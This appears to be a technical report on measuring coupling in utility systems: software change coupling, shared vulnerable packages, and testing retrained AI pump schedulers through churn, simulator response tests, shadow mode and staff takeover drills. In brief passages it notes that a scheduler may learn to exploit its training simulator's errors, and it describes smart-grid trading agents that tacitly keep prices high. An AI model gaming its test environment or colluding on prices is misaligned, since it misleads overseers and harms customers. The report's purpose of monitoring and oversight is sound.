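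| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | × | | × | | × | | × | | | |
| Tank limits | × | | × | × | × | | | × | | |
| Version number | × | × | × | × | | × | × | × | × | × |

Three of the ten commits change both the forecaster and the tank limits, so their support is 30 percent. The forecaster changes in four commits, so the confidence from forecaster to limits is 3/4 = 75 percent. The limits change in five, so the confidence in the other direction is 3/5 = 60 percent. The confidence from forecaster to version number is also 75 percent, but the version number changes in nine of the ten commits. Its lift is therefore 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83, while the lift for the tank limits is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5.

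Ten commits are too few for a conclusion. If the forecaster's four changes fell at random, at least three would coincide with changes to the tank limits about 26 percent of the time. Control software that receives six updates in ten years will never have enough history. The results also depend on working habits. If a team starts committing its work in larger batches, more files will appear to change together even if coupling has not increased.

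Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, studied 10,679 accepted pull requests, or batches of changes, to add-ons for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These add-ons consist largely of instructions in ordinary English. When developers changed an "agent" file, which defines a helper for a subtask, they also changed a "skill" file, which describes how to do a task, 56.6 percent of the time. This rate does not indicate strong coupling, because skill files changed in about 73 percent of all the pull requests, giving a lift of only 0.78.

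Agent files and command files, which contain prompts that users call by name, had a lower confidence of 32.7 percent and a lift of 1.40. The researchers found a reason for this in the text, where agents and commands refer to each other by name. A tool that reads only function calls would miss these references because they are written in English.

The study also covered scripts and their accompanying instructions. In 50 of 64 pull requests read by hand, the change to the script had required the change to the instructions. In one, replacing the name of an AI model meant editing 24 instruction files. If the supplier had retrained the model and kept its name, the repository's history would contain no record of the change, so retraining needs its own tests.

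Change coupling is most useful for finding links that other methods miss. *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) cites an analysis of Apache open-source projects in which 91 percent of the pairs that changed together had no static dependency. It also describes a mistake in HBase, a database system, where developers raised a library's version in the main settings file but overlooked a rule elsewhere that restricted the version, and had to correct it later.

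Past changes are an imperfect guide to such mistakes. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi tested several methods on 543 incomplete changes from 17 projects. The best method using only change coupling listed an overlooked item among its first ten suggestions in 32 percent of cases. Their own method, which also compares the wording of commits, did so in 40 percent.

Zhong, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think that frequent joint changes often reflect poor structure. In *What Characterizes Pairwise Modular Smells?*, they report an earlier study of 20 projects that looked for pairs of files that developers had put in separate modules but several automatic tools all grouped together. These pairs changed together almost three times as often as other pairs in separate modules.

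### Coupling over successive releases

Apolinário and de França's study of Spinnaker, which covers 17 releases, is the clearest record of service dependencies over time. They report the number of services and dependencies in the first and last releases, and the other figures can be derived from those counts.

| | Release 1.6 | Release 1.22 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Dependencies | 21 | 27 | +28.6% |
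| Average dependencies per service | 2.63 | 3.00 | +14.3% |
| Share of all possible dependencies | 37.5% | 37.5% | None |

The software's measured coupling rose 29 percent, 14 percent or not at all, depending on the denominator. At least one of the six new dependencies came with the new service, because Spinnaker's gateway calls every other service. The last row is the least useful for monitoring because its denominator, the number of possible dependencies, grows roughly with the square of the number of services. In the researchers' simulations, where systems grew by adding services, the share of possible dependencies that existed fell in every scenario, even when they deliberately made the design worse.

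The method raises an alert when three of four coupling measures show a trend, which happened in six of the eight overlapping ten-release periods. The trend test pairs each release in the first half of a period with one in the second half and counts how many pairs rose. Ten releases give five pairs, and if nothing were changing, all five would rise by chance one time in 32, or 3 percent. The method needs ten releases because eight give only four pairs, which would all rise by chance 6 percent of the time, above the usual 5 percent limit. With ten releases, a single falling pair would prevent the test from detecting a trend.

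A supplier that issues four releases a year takes more than two years to issue ten. A utility doesn't have to wait for a trend, because a list of dependencies doesn't have the sampling error that outage counts have, provided that the tests use every connection. An engineer can compare the lists for two releases, find each new dependency, and ask what it is for.

Apolinário and de França always found dependency changes that explained the largest movements in their measures. This is weak support for the method, because the measures are calculated from those same dependencies. They did not check whether alerts precede faults or slower maintenance, which would be a more meaningful test.

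In *Centrality Change Proneness*, Bakhtin, Esposito and colleagues (2025) propose a different warning sign, a service's tendency to change in centrality. Centrality describes how well connected a service is, taking into account how well connected its neighbours are. They ranked services by this tendency, reasoning that a service whose position keeps shifting may have unclear responsibilities. They tried this on seven releases of Train Ticket, a demonstration booking application with 42 services.

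The ranking was almost unrelated to the code's size, complexity or quality. Of 1,022 tests, 71 were significant, and 70 of those concerned the first release, whose score is undefined because there is no earlier release to compare it with. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the ranking offers new information and can serve as an early indicator of decline. But a ranking drawn at random would also be unrelated to the other measures, and they did not check theirs against faults. For now, a jump in a service's ranking is only a reason to look at what changed.

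Dependencies can also concentrate in a few services. Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta (2026), in *The Dependency Black Hole*, mapped a company's product made up of 267 microservices. Most had few dependencies, while a small group, including services for logins and access rights, had a far larger share. They suggest that new services connect to this core because it is the easiest option, and that services close to the core risk becoming part of it. Staff at the company found this account plausible.

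However, the study examines the product at only one point in time, so it doesn't measure the change that its theory describes. Zabardast and colleagues cite work that did track change, including an analysis of seven large collections of software packages in which dependencies became more concentrated over the years. The water utility could track change in its own software by recording, at each release, how many programs rely on the login service and how many would stop without it.

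### Evidence on faults

Baldwin and colleagues cite two studies in which components with more coupling changed more often and had more defects. They themselves use propagation cost to describe the structure of programs, but do not test whether it predicts faults.

The evidence linking change coupling to defects is mixed. In Kitabayashi and Kobayashi's review, two studies found that methods or files with more change coupling had more defects. Two others found that the number of joint changes was not useful for predicting defects in larger modules. In one of these, simpler measures, such as how often developers had revised a module, worked better. One of the teams that found a link attributes the disagreement partly to differences in component size and the number of developers.

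Highly coupled files can have more faults than other files even if coupling has no effect on faults. Suppose that 40 percent of frequently revised files have a fault, compared with 10 percent of the rest, regardless of coupling. If 80 percent of highly coupled files are frequently revised, 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 percent of them will have a fault. If only 20 percent of the other files are frequently revised, 16 percent of them will have a fault. Highly coupled files would then be about twice as likely to have a fault, but only because more of them are frequently revised.

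A utility with enough fault reports can run a fairer test by calculating the measures at one release, counting the faults that appear before the next, and checking whether the measures improve a prediction based only on size and past revisions. If they don't, the dependency list is still useful for deciding what to test after an update, but a rising score alone isn't a good reason to delay a release.

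None of the studies in this section followed software that runs a power grid or a water system, or compared a coupling measure with service outages. Defect totals give equal weight to a fault in an unread report and a fault that stops the pumps.

### Shared packages

Most programs also contain packages, pieces of ready-made code that other people maintain. In *What Is Under the Hood?*, Tamanna and Uddin (2026) examined the packages in 904 public software projects for the construction industry, such as tools for building design and site monitoring. Their scanner could analyse only 494 of the projects. Of these, 395 (80 percent) contained at least one package version with a published security flaw. In 69 percent of the affected projects, there was a flawed version of at least one of two packages, one for processing web page styles and one for handling domain names. Ten packages together accounted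 for flawed versions in 90 percent of the affected projects.

Unrelated tools therefore share many of the same weaknesses, and so do commercial products. Tamanna and Uddin cite a 2025 notice about 20 flaws in one component that Autodesk ships with several products, including Civil 3D and InfraWorks, which engineers use to design roads and other infrastructure.

A shared package is a case of common-mode coupling because it exposes every application that uses it to the same fault. Tamanna and Uddin state that this does not establish that failures spread from one application to another. They also did not check whether each program runs the flawed code, so they did not show that attackers could exploit the flaws. Some of the packages are development tools that never ship to a program's users.

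The exposure can still account for most of the risk that all the programs fail at once. Suppose each of four programs at the utility has an independent 5 percent chance of failing in a given week. The chance that all four fail is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. If they also share a package with a 1 percent chance of a fault that stops all four, the chance of losing them together rises to about 1 percent, roughly 1,600 times higher. Each program's own failure rate rises only from 5 to about 6 percent, which would be hard to notice when monitoring a single program.

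Sorting an outage log by start time would make the four failures look like a cascade, as it does with storm damage. But all four programs contain the same flaw, so cutting the connections between them would not help. It would help to correct the package in all four or use a different package in some of them.

To track this exposure, the utility needs a software bill of materials for each product, listing its components and their versions. It can then count how many of its essential programs contain the same version of each package, and repeat the count after every update. Better records will raise the count at first. In Tamanna and Uddin's sample, 96 percent of projects with files that record exact package versions had a known flaw, compared with 80 percent of all scanned projects, probably in part because those files also list the packages that other packages require. The utility should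 therefore compare only products whose lists are equally complete. It should also add each shared package to its list of shared hazards.

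## Testing how a retrained AI controller changes coupling

A software bill of materials shows when a supplier has replaced one package with another. It is much less useful when the supplier retrains a model, because the new version usually has the same name, inputs and connections as the old one. A utility therefore has to test what the controller does, preferably before the new version runs the pumps, to find out whether retraining has changed its coupling.

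### Where AI controllers act and where they advise

Most public information describes types of use, not named sites. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies from seven countries, sorts these uses by how close they are to the equipment.

| Level | Examples that CISA lists | Acts or advises |
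|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | Small trained models that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state | Acts |
| Supervision of one process | Models that alert operators to early signs of equipment faults | Advises |
| Supervision of a whole site | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend operating decisions | Advises, but acts in practice if staff approve nearly everything |
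| Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve office workflows | Mostly advises |

The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how common they are. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It also warns that a water utility's pipes might run dry if an AI-enabled control system failed. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's national science agency, found that the public evidence varies a good deal from sector to sector.

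Google first used a DeepMind model to recommend cooling settings that its data centre operators then applied. By 2018, it let the model set them directly under the operators' supervision. This removed the delay while operators read and carried out each recommendation, which made the coupling faster even where the settings were the same.

Some AI controllers may not appear in any inventory. Thapa and colleagues describe staff using public chatbots without approval for troubleshooting and operational decisions. An engineer who asks a chatbot for pump settings and enters them creates an unrecorded dependency.

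### Dependence in both directions

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI also needs infrastructure, because its data centres use power and water and it relies on telecommunications to move information. This makes the relationship an interdependency at the level of whole sectors. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the same point to argue that the US government should give the AI sector that status. Both are policy arguments, and neither includes an estimate of how strong the links are or how quickly disruption would spread through them.

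An interdependency between sectors doesn't imply one at a particular site. If the hypothetical utility runs its scheduler on a computer in its own control room, the scheduler depends on the local grid but not on a data centre. If the supplier runs it in a data centre 500 kilometres away, the pumps depend on that centre's power, cooling water and telecom link. The dependency is mutual only if the data centre also buys water from the utility, or power from a grid that the pumps noticeably affect. The inventory therefore needs a row for the link from the data centre to the scheduler, and another for any link back to the data centre.

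Thapa and colleagues focus mainly on how AI could spread failures between infrastructures. They describe software links that bypass physical separation, several operators relying on one model, and protective systems that make a disturbance worse. They also argue that failures that used to take hours to spread could spread at the speed of automation, leaving operators no time to respond. However, only 23 of the 226 sources they reviewed are relevant to such spread, and they call the evidence sparse, so their account is best treated as a list of changes to test for.

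### Why retraining can change coupling unseen

Retraining changes most of a learned model's parameters, so comparing the old and new files shows engineers almost nothing about what the pumps will now do. In a conventional controller, the same comparison would identify the line of code that changed.

A very small model is enough to show the problem. Suppose the scheduler uses two inputs. P is 1 when power is expensive and E is 1 from 2 to 9 p.m., and both are otherwise 0. The scheduler calculates

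$$\text{score} = w\,P + (1-w)\,E$$

and stops the pumps when the score is 0.75 or more. In the training data power was expensive in exactly those seven hours, so P and E were always equal and every value of w fits the data perfectly.

| Situation | P | E | Version with w = 0 | Version with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0 | 0 | Pumps run | Pumps run |
| Ordinary evening | 1 | 1 | Pumps stop | Pumps stop |
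| Price spike at 3 a.m. | 1 | 0 | Pumps run | Pumps stop |
| Cheap evening | 0 | 1 | Pumps stop | Pumps run |

The first version follows the time of day and ignores the price, while the second follows the price completely, even when the price is wrong. Both have the same code, wiring and list of inputs. Which one the utility gets may depend on the model's random starting values or on a few unusual hours in the new training data.

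Sculley and colleagues at Google described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), calling it entanglement and summarizing it as "changing anything changes everything". A model mixes its inputs, so changing one input, or the data behind it, can change how much weight the model gives to all the others.

Later work suggests that better training can reduce the problem but not remove it. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, trained a small image classifier on 1,000 pictures and adjusted each training step to avoid working against any single picture. The model reached 100 percent accuracy on those pictures, but some of its correct answers still became wrong during training.

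Language models show the same effect between releases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open-weight models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of coding problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those.

A utility may not know that its AI model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers that change a hosted model without changing the address that customers' software sends requests to, so customers have to work out the effects afterwards. Keeping an old version is only a temporary solution, because providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). Both points apply mainly to hosted language models, which CISA places mostly in the business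 network. A pump scheduler is more likely to be a smaller model that the utility can keep for as long as it likes.

Refusing all updates is also risky. CISA warns of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer resemble its training data. If the town grows and the scheduler isn't updated, the tank will run lower every evening.

### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

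The cheapest test is to give both versions the same recorded inputs and count how often their outputs differ. The result is the predictive churn, which Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, write as

$$C(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[A(x_i) \neq B(x_i)\right]$$

where A and B are the two versions, the x's are the n inputs, and the bracket counts 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they match.

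Accuracy alone is a poor guide to churn, the share of cases on which two models' predictions differ. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compare a model that is 90 percent accurate with one that is 91 percent accurate. If the second corrects a tenth of the first one's errors and makes no new ones, they differ on 1 percent of cases. If they never make an error on the same case, they differ on 10 + 9 = 19 percent. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 17 percent, close to the worst case.

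Some of these changes are improvements, so Adam and colleagues separately count the cases that go from right to wrong. In the worst case above, the new version is newly right on 10 percent of cases and newly wrong on 9 percent. Sheng and Lu would report that 9 percent as 10 percent, because they divide by the number of cases the old version had right. Anyone comparing two reports should check which denominator each uses.

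Real updates can make a model fail on many cases it previously got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this loss in language models that judge search results. Upgrading from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6 percent of the correct judgements. One Gemini upgrade lost 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another, so a supplier's figure may not apply to a customer who words the task differently.

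Reverting to the old version can also introduce errors. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the old model's correct judgements, but reverting lost 21.8 percent of the new model's. A utility that has run a new scheduler for months should test a rollback as carefully as an update.

A signal that predicted which cases an update will break would save work. Sheng and Lu tried several, including the model's own confidence, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of cases back to the old model, which gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three comparisons they highlight. Until a better method is available, the utility has to run both versions and compare the results.

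A pump schedule raises another difficulty, because often nobody knows which of two schedules was right. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, studied image labels with no known correct answers. They estimate the probability of each answer from all the versions so far, and change a stored answer only if

$$\frac{p(\text{new answer})}{p(\text{old answer})} > \frac{\text{cost of a harmful change}}{\text{gain from a helpful change}}$$

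If a harmful change does ten times as much harm as a helpful one does good, the new answer must be more than ten times as probable as the old one to replace it. With probabilities of 0.80 for the new answer and 0.15 for the old one, the ratio is only 5.3, so the method keeps the old answer. The method assumes that different model versions make independent errors, which Träuble and colleagues accept is unlikely to hold exactly for models with similar training data.

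Churn is a poor measure of coupling even when it is estimated accurately. In the small example, the two versions have zero churn on ordinary days. If 1 percent of the hours in the record have an unusual price, churn over the whole record is only 1 percent, although one version ignores the price and the other follows it completely.

The effect of a change also depends on the time of day. Suppose the old version fills the hypothetical tank to 1,800 cubic metres and stops the pumps at 2 p.m. The town uses 200 cubic metres an hour, so 800 are left at 7 p.m., enough for four hours. The retrained version stops the pumps at 1 p.m. and leaves 600, enough for three. The two versions differ in one hour out of 24, a churn of 4.2 percent. If they had differed at 3 a.m. instead and the tank had still filled by the afternoon, churn would have been the same but the evening buffer time would not have changed.

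Replaying old records can also hide part of the change, because one of the scheduler's inputs is the tank level, which depends on its earlier decisions. The old version's decisions left 1,000 cubic metres in the tank at 6 p.m., so the replay gives the new version that level. The new version's own decisions would have left 800, and it might then have acted differently.

Rare conditions need their own test cases. If the new version misbehaves in a situation that occurs in one hour out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 hours has a 37 percent chance of missing that situation. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping a permanent set of test cases and adding a fresh set with unfamiliar conditions at each update. It also proposes counting changes in the type of outcome, such as whether the system answers, refuses or asks a person. That count would miss a scheduler that still runs the pumps but at half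 the speed, so the utility should compare pump power as well as whether the pumps are on.

The supplier can help choose the cases to test. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the examples on which equally good models disagree often include most of those whose predictions change when a model is later updated. A supplier could train five versions of the scheduler on the same data and list the hours on which they disagree, and engineers could study those hours before the next retraining.

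These studies show that churn exists and is easy to count. They used classifiers and language models, and none compared churn with the behaviour of physical equipment.

### Disturbing a neighbouring system in simulation

Measuring coupling directly means changing something in one system and seeing what happens in the other. For the scheduler this is safest in a simulator that contains the tank, the pumps, the town's demand and the electricity price. Each version needs two runs, one with a disturbance and one without, and the response is the difference between them:

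$$r(t) = y_{\text{disturbed}}(t) - y_{\text{undisturbed}}(t)$$

Here y is the quantity of interest, such as pump power. The strength of the response is the largest absolute value of r, and its delay is the time until r passes a fixed level.

In this invented test, the price doubles for two hours in the morning while the pumps run at full power and deliver 300 cubic metres an hour.

| | Old version | Retrained version |
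|---|---|---|
| Pump power before the price rise | 100 kW | 100 kW |
| Largest cut in pump power | 40 kW | 90 kW |
| Delay before the cut | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Water not pumped by the end of the two hours | 120 m³ | About 520 m³ |
| Time that water would have supplied the town | 36 minutes | 2.6 hours |

The coupling from price to pumps has become both stronger and faster, and the two changes need different remedies. Limiting how much the scheduler may cut pumping would weaken the coupling, and requiring the scheduler to wait for half an hour of high prices before cutting would restore some of the delay.

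The test should cover disturbances of several sizes, in both directions and at different times of day, since a learned model may not respond when a price doubles but shut everything down when it triples. It should also measure how the water network affects the grid, for example by simulating a burst main and recording how the pumps' demand for power changes.

Both runs in a pair should use the same weather and random variations in demand. Suppose pump power has a standard deviation of 50 kW across runs, and paired runs have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between paired runs then has a standard deviation of 16 kW, compared with 71 kW for unrelated runs, so the test needs about a twentieth as many runs.

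The utility can estimate the simulator's error if it has a record of a real disturbance. If the old version cut pump power by 55 kW in a real price spike last winter and by 40 kW in a simulation of the same spike, the error is 15 kW. A simulated difference of 50 kW between versions is then probably real, but a difference of 10 kW could easily be simulator error.

That check covers only the old version, and the errors it finds may differ for the new one. The new version may run the tank down to levels the old one never reached, where nobody has compared the simulator with reality. If the supplier trained the scheduler in the same simulator, the scheduler may also have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, so a second simulator from a different source makes a fairer test.

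Larger assumptions can reverse a result. In simulations of the Polish grid by Korkali and colleagues, whether more coupling made the grid safer depended on what happened to a substation that lost its control link. A simulated power cut can therefore mislead if the simulator misrepresents how the pumps behave without the scheduler.

Engineers routinely simulate faults this way. Comparing two trained versions of one controller across the boundary between systems is still mostly a proposal, because research test rigs usually model a single bounded system, according to Thapa and colleagues.

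### Running the new version in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new version receives live data and calculates its schedule while the old version continues to run the pumps. Engineers log and compare the outputs of both. The test includes the late readings, missing values and odd weather that a simulator tends to leave out, and a mistake by the new version does no harm.

The length of the shadow run depends on how rare the important conditions are. If price spikes come at random about once a month, three months of shadow running have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A supplier that retrains every three months would have the next version ready by then. For a summer heatwave that comes once a year on average, reaching the same chance would take three years, so the utility has to use recorded or simulated heatwaves instead.

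Shadow mode shares a weakness with replaying old records, because the old version still controls the tank level and the new version's decisions don't affect it. Grid operators and neighbouring utilities also keep responding to the old version. Shadow mode can therefore show that the new version would have stopped the pumps at 1 p.m., but not how the tank level and price would have changed afterwards or how the operators would have responded.

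A cautious live trial can show some of this. The utility could choose at random each morning which version will run the pumps, with an engineer ready to take over, and compare the tank levels at 7 p.m. If the 7 p.m. level has a day-to-day standard deviation of 150 cubic metres, detecting an average difference of 100 takes about 35 days with each version, and detecting a difference of 200 takes about nine. Starting each day with a full tank keeps one version's decisions from affecting the other's results.

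### Timing how long staff can manage without it

The scheduler is a supplier to the pumps, so the inventory should include a buffer time for losing it. That time depends on people as much as on the tank. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers and leave fewer chances for people to intervene.

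Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the total time from the first unsafe behaviour until someone contains it. A detector that raises an alarm within seconds is little use if nobody can interpret the alarm or has the authority to act on it. The utility can time each step by running a drill on a quiet day, with the tank full, in which the scheduler wrongly stops the pumps.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
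| Notice that the pumps should be running | 40 minutes |
| Reach somebody who can decide | 45 minutes |
| Find the cause and decide to take over | 35 minutes |
| Start the pumps by hand and confirm that the tank is filling | 30 minutes |
| Total | 2.5 hours |

The total can then be compared with how long the water would last when the tank is at its lowest, at 7 p.m., leaving out the fire service's reserve. The old version leaves the town two and a half hours of water, exactly as long as the staff need. The retrained version leaves an hour and a half, so the staff would be an hour too late. The update did not change the staff's skill, so the utility can repeat the drill once or twice a year and redo only the subtraction after every retraining.

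A longer drill tests how many days the staff could keep running the pumps by hand. Three operators who know how to do this can cover three eight-hour shifts, but only until one of them falls ill. The drill should include a night and an evening peak, because running the pumps is easier at noon with the manager watching.

Drill results tend to make a utility look better prepared than it is, because staff who know that a drill is coming will be near the controls, and they get faster with practice. Few utilities will run many drills, and even five successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 45 percent.

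### Many sites with the same model

The tests so far concern one utility, but a supplier may retrain a model for a hundred customers at once. This is common-mode coupling, and one site's records can't reveal it. Suppose that n sites each have a power demand that swings around its usual level with a standard deviation of σ, and that every pair of sites has a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their total is

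$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

For 100 large sites that each swing by 1 MW, the results are:

| Correlation between sites (ρ) | Swing in the total | Number of independent sites with the same relative swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 MW | 100 |
| 0.1 | 33 MW | 9 |
| 0.5 | 71 MW | 2 |
| 1 | 100 MW | 1 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be easy to overlook in a plot of two sites' demand, but it more than triples the swing the grid has to absorb. If the grid operator keeps enough reserve for three standard deviations, the reserve it needs rises from 30 to 99 MW. Each site still swings by 1 MW, so no customer would notice the change.

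The grid operator can estimate the average correlation, ρ, without comparing all 4,950 pairs of sites. For n sites, the variance of the total divided by the sum of the sites' variances is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. If the total has a standard deviation of 20 MW before an update, the ratio is 400/100 = 4 and ρ is 0.03. If the standard deviation is 33 MW afterwards, the ratio is 10.9 and ρ is 0.1.

Weather can also raise the correlation, since a hot week increases demand everywhere. A staged update helps separate the two causes. The supplier can retrain the controllers at 50 randomly chosen sites a month before the other 50. Both groups then have the same weather, so a higher correlation among the retrained sites suggests that the retrained model is the cause.

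Staging also protects against many sites changing their load at once, which the formula leaves out. If 100 sites each have pumps that use 1 MW, an update that makes every scheduler stop its pumps at 1 p.m. instead of 2 p.m. would shift 100 MW at the same minute.

### Do different models fail independently?

Measurements on language models suggest that buying controllers from different suppliers would only partly prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company,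 and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A utility that always buys the best model available may therefore make errors similar to those of other utilities.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this with

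$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

where "observed" is the share of cases with at least one model wrong in which both gave the same wrong answer. "Expected" is the share that would arise by chance, given how often each model errs and how tempting the other models found each wrong answer. An observed share of 25 percent and an expected one of 10 percent, for example, give a κ of 0.17.

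The study tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and judged how similar the models were by how well a compression program could shrink their written answers together. The average κ, which measures excess shared errors, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess but didn't remove it. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and κ was a weak −0.216, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation.

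Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not identify which one.

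A simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to a group of separate users. Each firm in a simulated job market interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When language models did the ranking, about 20 percent got none.

These percentages cannot be used as ρ in the formula, because giving the same wrong answer on a test is different from cutting pump power in the same minute. Smaller models that are each trained on one utility's data may also vary more than language models, which are trained on much the same text. But even very different schedulers can act together if they use the same price forecast. The findings are a good reason not to assume that ρ is zero, and grid operators will have to measure its value from power demand.

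### When everyone else responds

Each of these tests keeps everything outside the controller fixed, or lets it respond only in ways the simulator's designers foresaw. Suppose a retrained scheduler moves 1 MW of pumping from 5 p.m. to 6 p.m., when power is usually cheaper. The simulated price stays the same, and the test records a saving. If 100 sites make the same move, they add 100 MW at 6 p.m., which may become the new peak. At the next retraining, the schedulers learn from the new prices and may all move again.

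*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes patterns of this kind in a hierarchical smart grid. In one, trading agents follow one another and make prices unstable. In another, agents keep prices high without agreeing to do so. These scenarios are constructed to show what could happen, and the study does not estimate how likely they are.

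People also adapt to the retrained controller. A grid operator that comes to count on the pumps switching off may hold less reserve. A simulation run before the update would miss this, because the operator changes its plans only after seeing the new version in operation.

A staged update also gives a partial check. The supplier can repeat the price test when 5, 25 and then 100 sites have the new version, using the real price at each stage. If the response per site changes as more sites join, the result from the first five can't be used to predict how 100 will behave.

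## Running a monitoring programme and checking that it works

Tests before a release can't fully show how the grid operator, neighbouring utilities and the utility's own staff will respond to a new version of a controller, so someone has to keep measuring after it goes live. That means deciding what to measure, how often to measure it and which readings an engineer should investigate. It also means checking periodically that the programme would detect a real change.

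### Choosing and combining measures

Every measure has a false reading that it is especially prone to.

| Measure | What it detects | Data needed | How often to update | Typical false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency inventory | New links, lost links, untested backup | Contracts, drawings, interviews | Yearly, and when a listed item changes | An old entry looks as reliable as a new one |
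| Buffer time | How long a user lasts without a supplier | Stock and rate of use | Hourly | A hot day looks like a change in the controller |
| Dependent fraction (q) | How near two networks are to abrupt collapse | Both network maps, disconnection tests | Yearly | Sites that have a link count as sites that need it |
| Propagation rate (λ) | Further outages per outage | Outage start times | Yearly, over many years | A stormy year looks like faster spread |
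| Restoration curves | Which service recovers first, and by how much | Daily service counts | After each disaster | Shared damage looks like dependence |
| Transfer entropy | Which series helps to predict the other | Hourly records of both systems | Weekly or monthly | A perfectly regular link reads as no link |
| Propagation cost | New indirect paths through software | Source code | Each release | Unrelated new modules lower the figure |
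| Change coupling | Files that developers change together | Change history | Each release | Larger batches of changes look like coupling |
| Predictive churn | How often two model versions differ | Recorded inputs, both versions | Each model version | A low figure hides a change in rare conditions |
| Response test | Strength and delay of a reaction | A simulator | Each model version | Simulator error looks like a change |
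| Correlation between sites | Sites acting together | Power demand at many sites | Monthly | A heatwave looks like a shared model |

The last column is the best guide to which measures to combine. Hot weather distorts both buffer time and the correlation between sites, so neither can check the other. A paired response test can check either of them because it uses the same weather in both runs. It can also explain a fall in transfer entropy by showing whether the pumps have stopped responding to the price or have only become predictable.

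Some readings are easier to interpret when split into their components. Suppose the hypothetical water utility raised its tank's usual 7 p.m. level to 1,100 cubic metres after the drill in which its staff took two and a half hours to take over. Subtracting the 300 reserved for the fire service leaves 800, or four hours' supply at 200 an hour. One July evening, the reading is three hours. If the usable stock is 600 and the town is drawing 200 an hour, the scheduler or a pump has left the tank short. If the usable stock is still 800 and the town is drawing 267 an hour, people are probably watering their gardens, and retraining the scheduler would waste money.

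Averaging several coupling measures into the single score that managers often ask for makes a large change in one measure hard to see. If one of four independent measures, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, worsens by 3 while the others stay the same, the average moves by 0.75. The average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the score is only 1.5 standard deviations from normal, which is too small a change to prompt an investigation.

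### Scheduled measures and triggered ones

Operators should measure buffer time, transfer entropy and the correlation between sites on a schedule, because these change without notice with weather, prices and other companies' decisions. Churn and response tests compare conditions before and after an event, so operators should run them when an event occurs.

| Event | Repeat before it takes effect | Watch afterwards |
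|---|---|---|
| New version of the scheduler's model | Churn, response test, comparison of buffer time with the staff's takeover time | Evening buffer time, correlation with other sites |
| New supplier of price data | Inventory rows for the supplier and its own suppliers, tests with the feed off and with false prices | Lag between price and pumps |
| Lower limit on the tank level | Buffer time, response test at the new limit | Daily minimum buffer time |
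| Telephone exchange moves to the pumps' substation | List of shared hazards, drill without phones | Outages that hit both |

A changed operating limit may let the scheduler run the tank down to levels that nobody has tested. It is also the easiest of these changes to approve without proper checks, because the model and its code stay the same.

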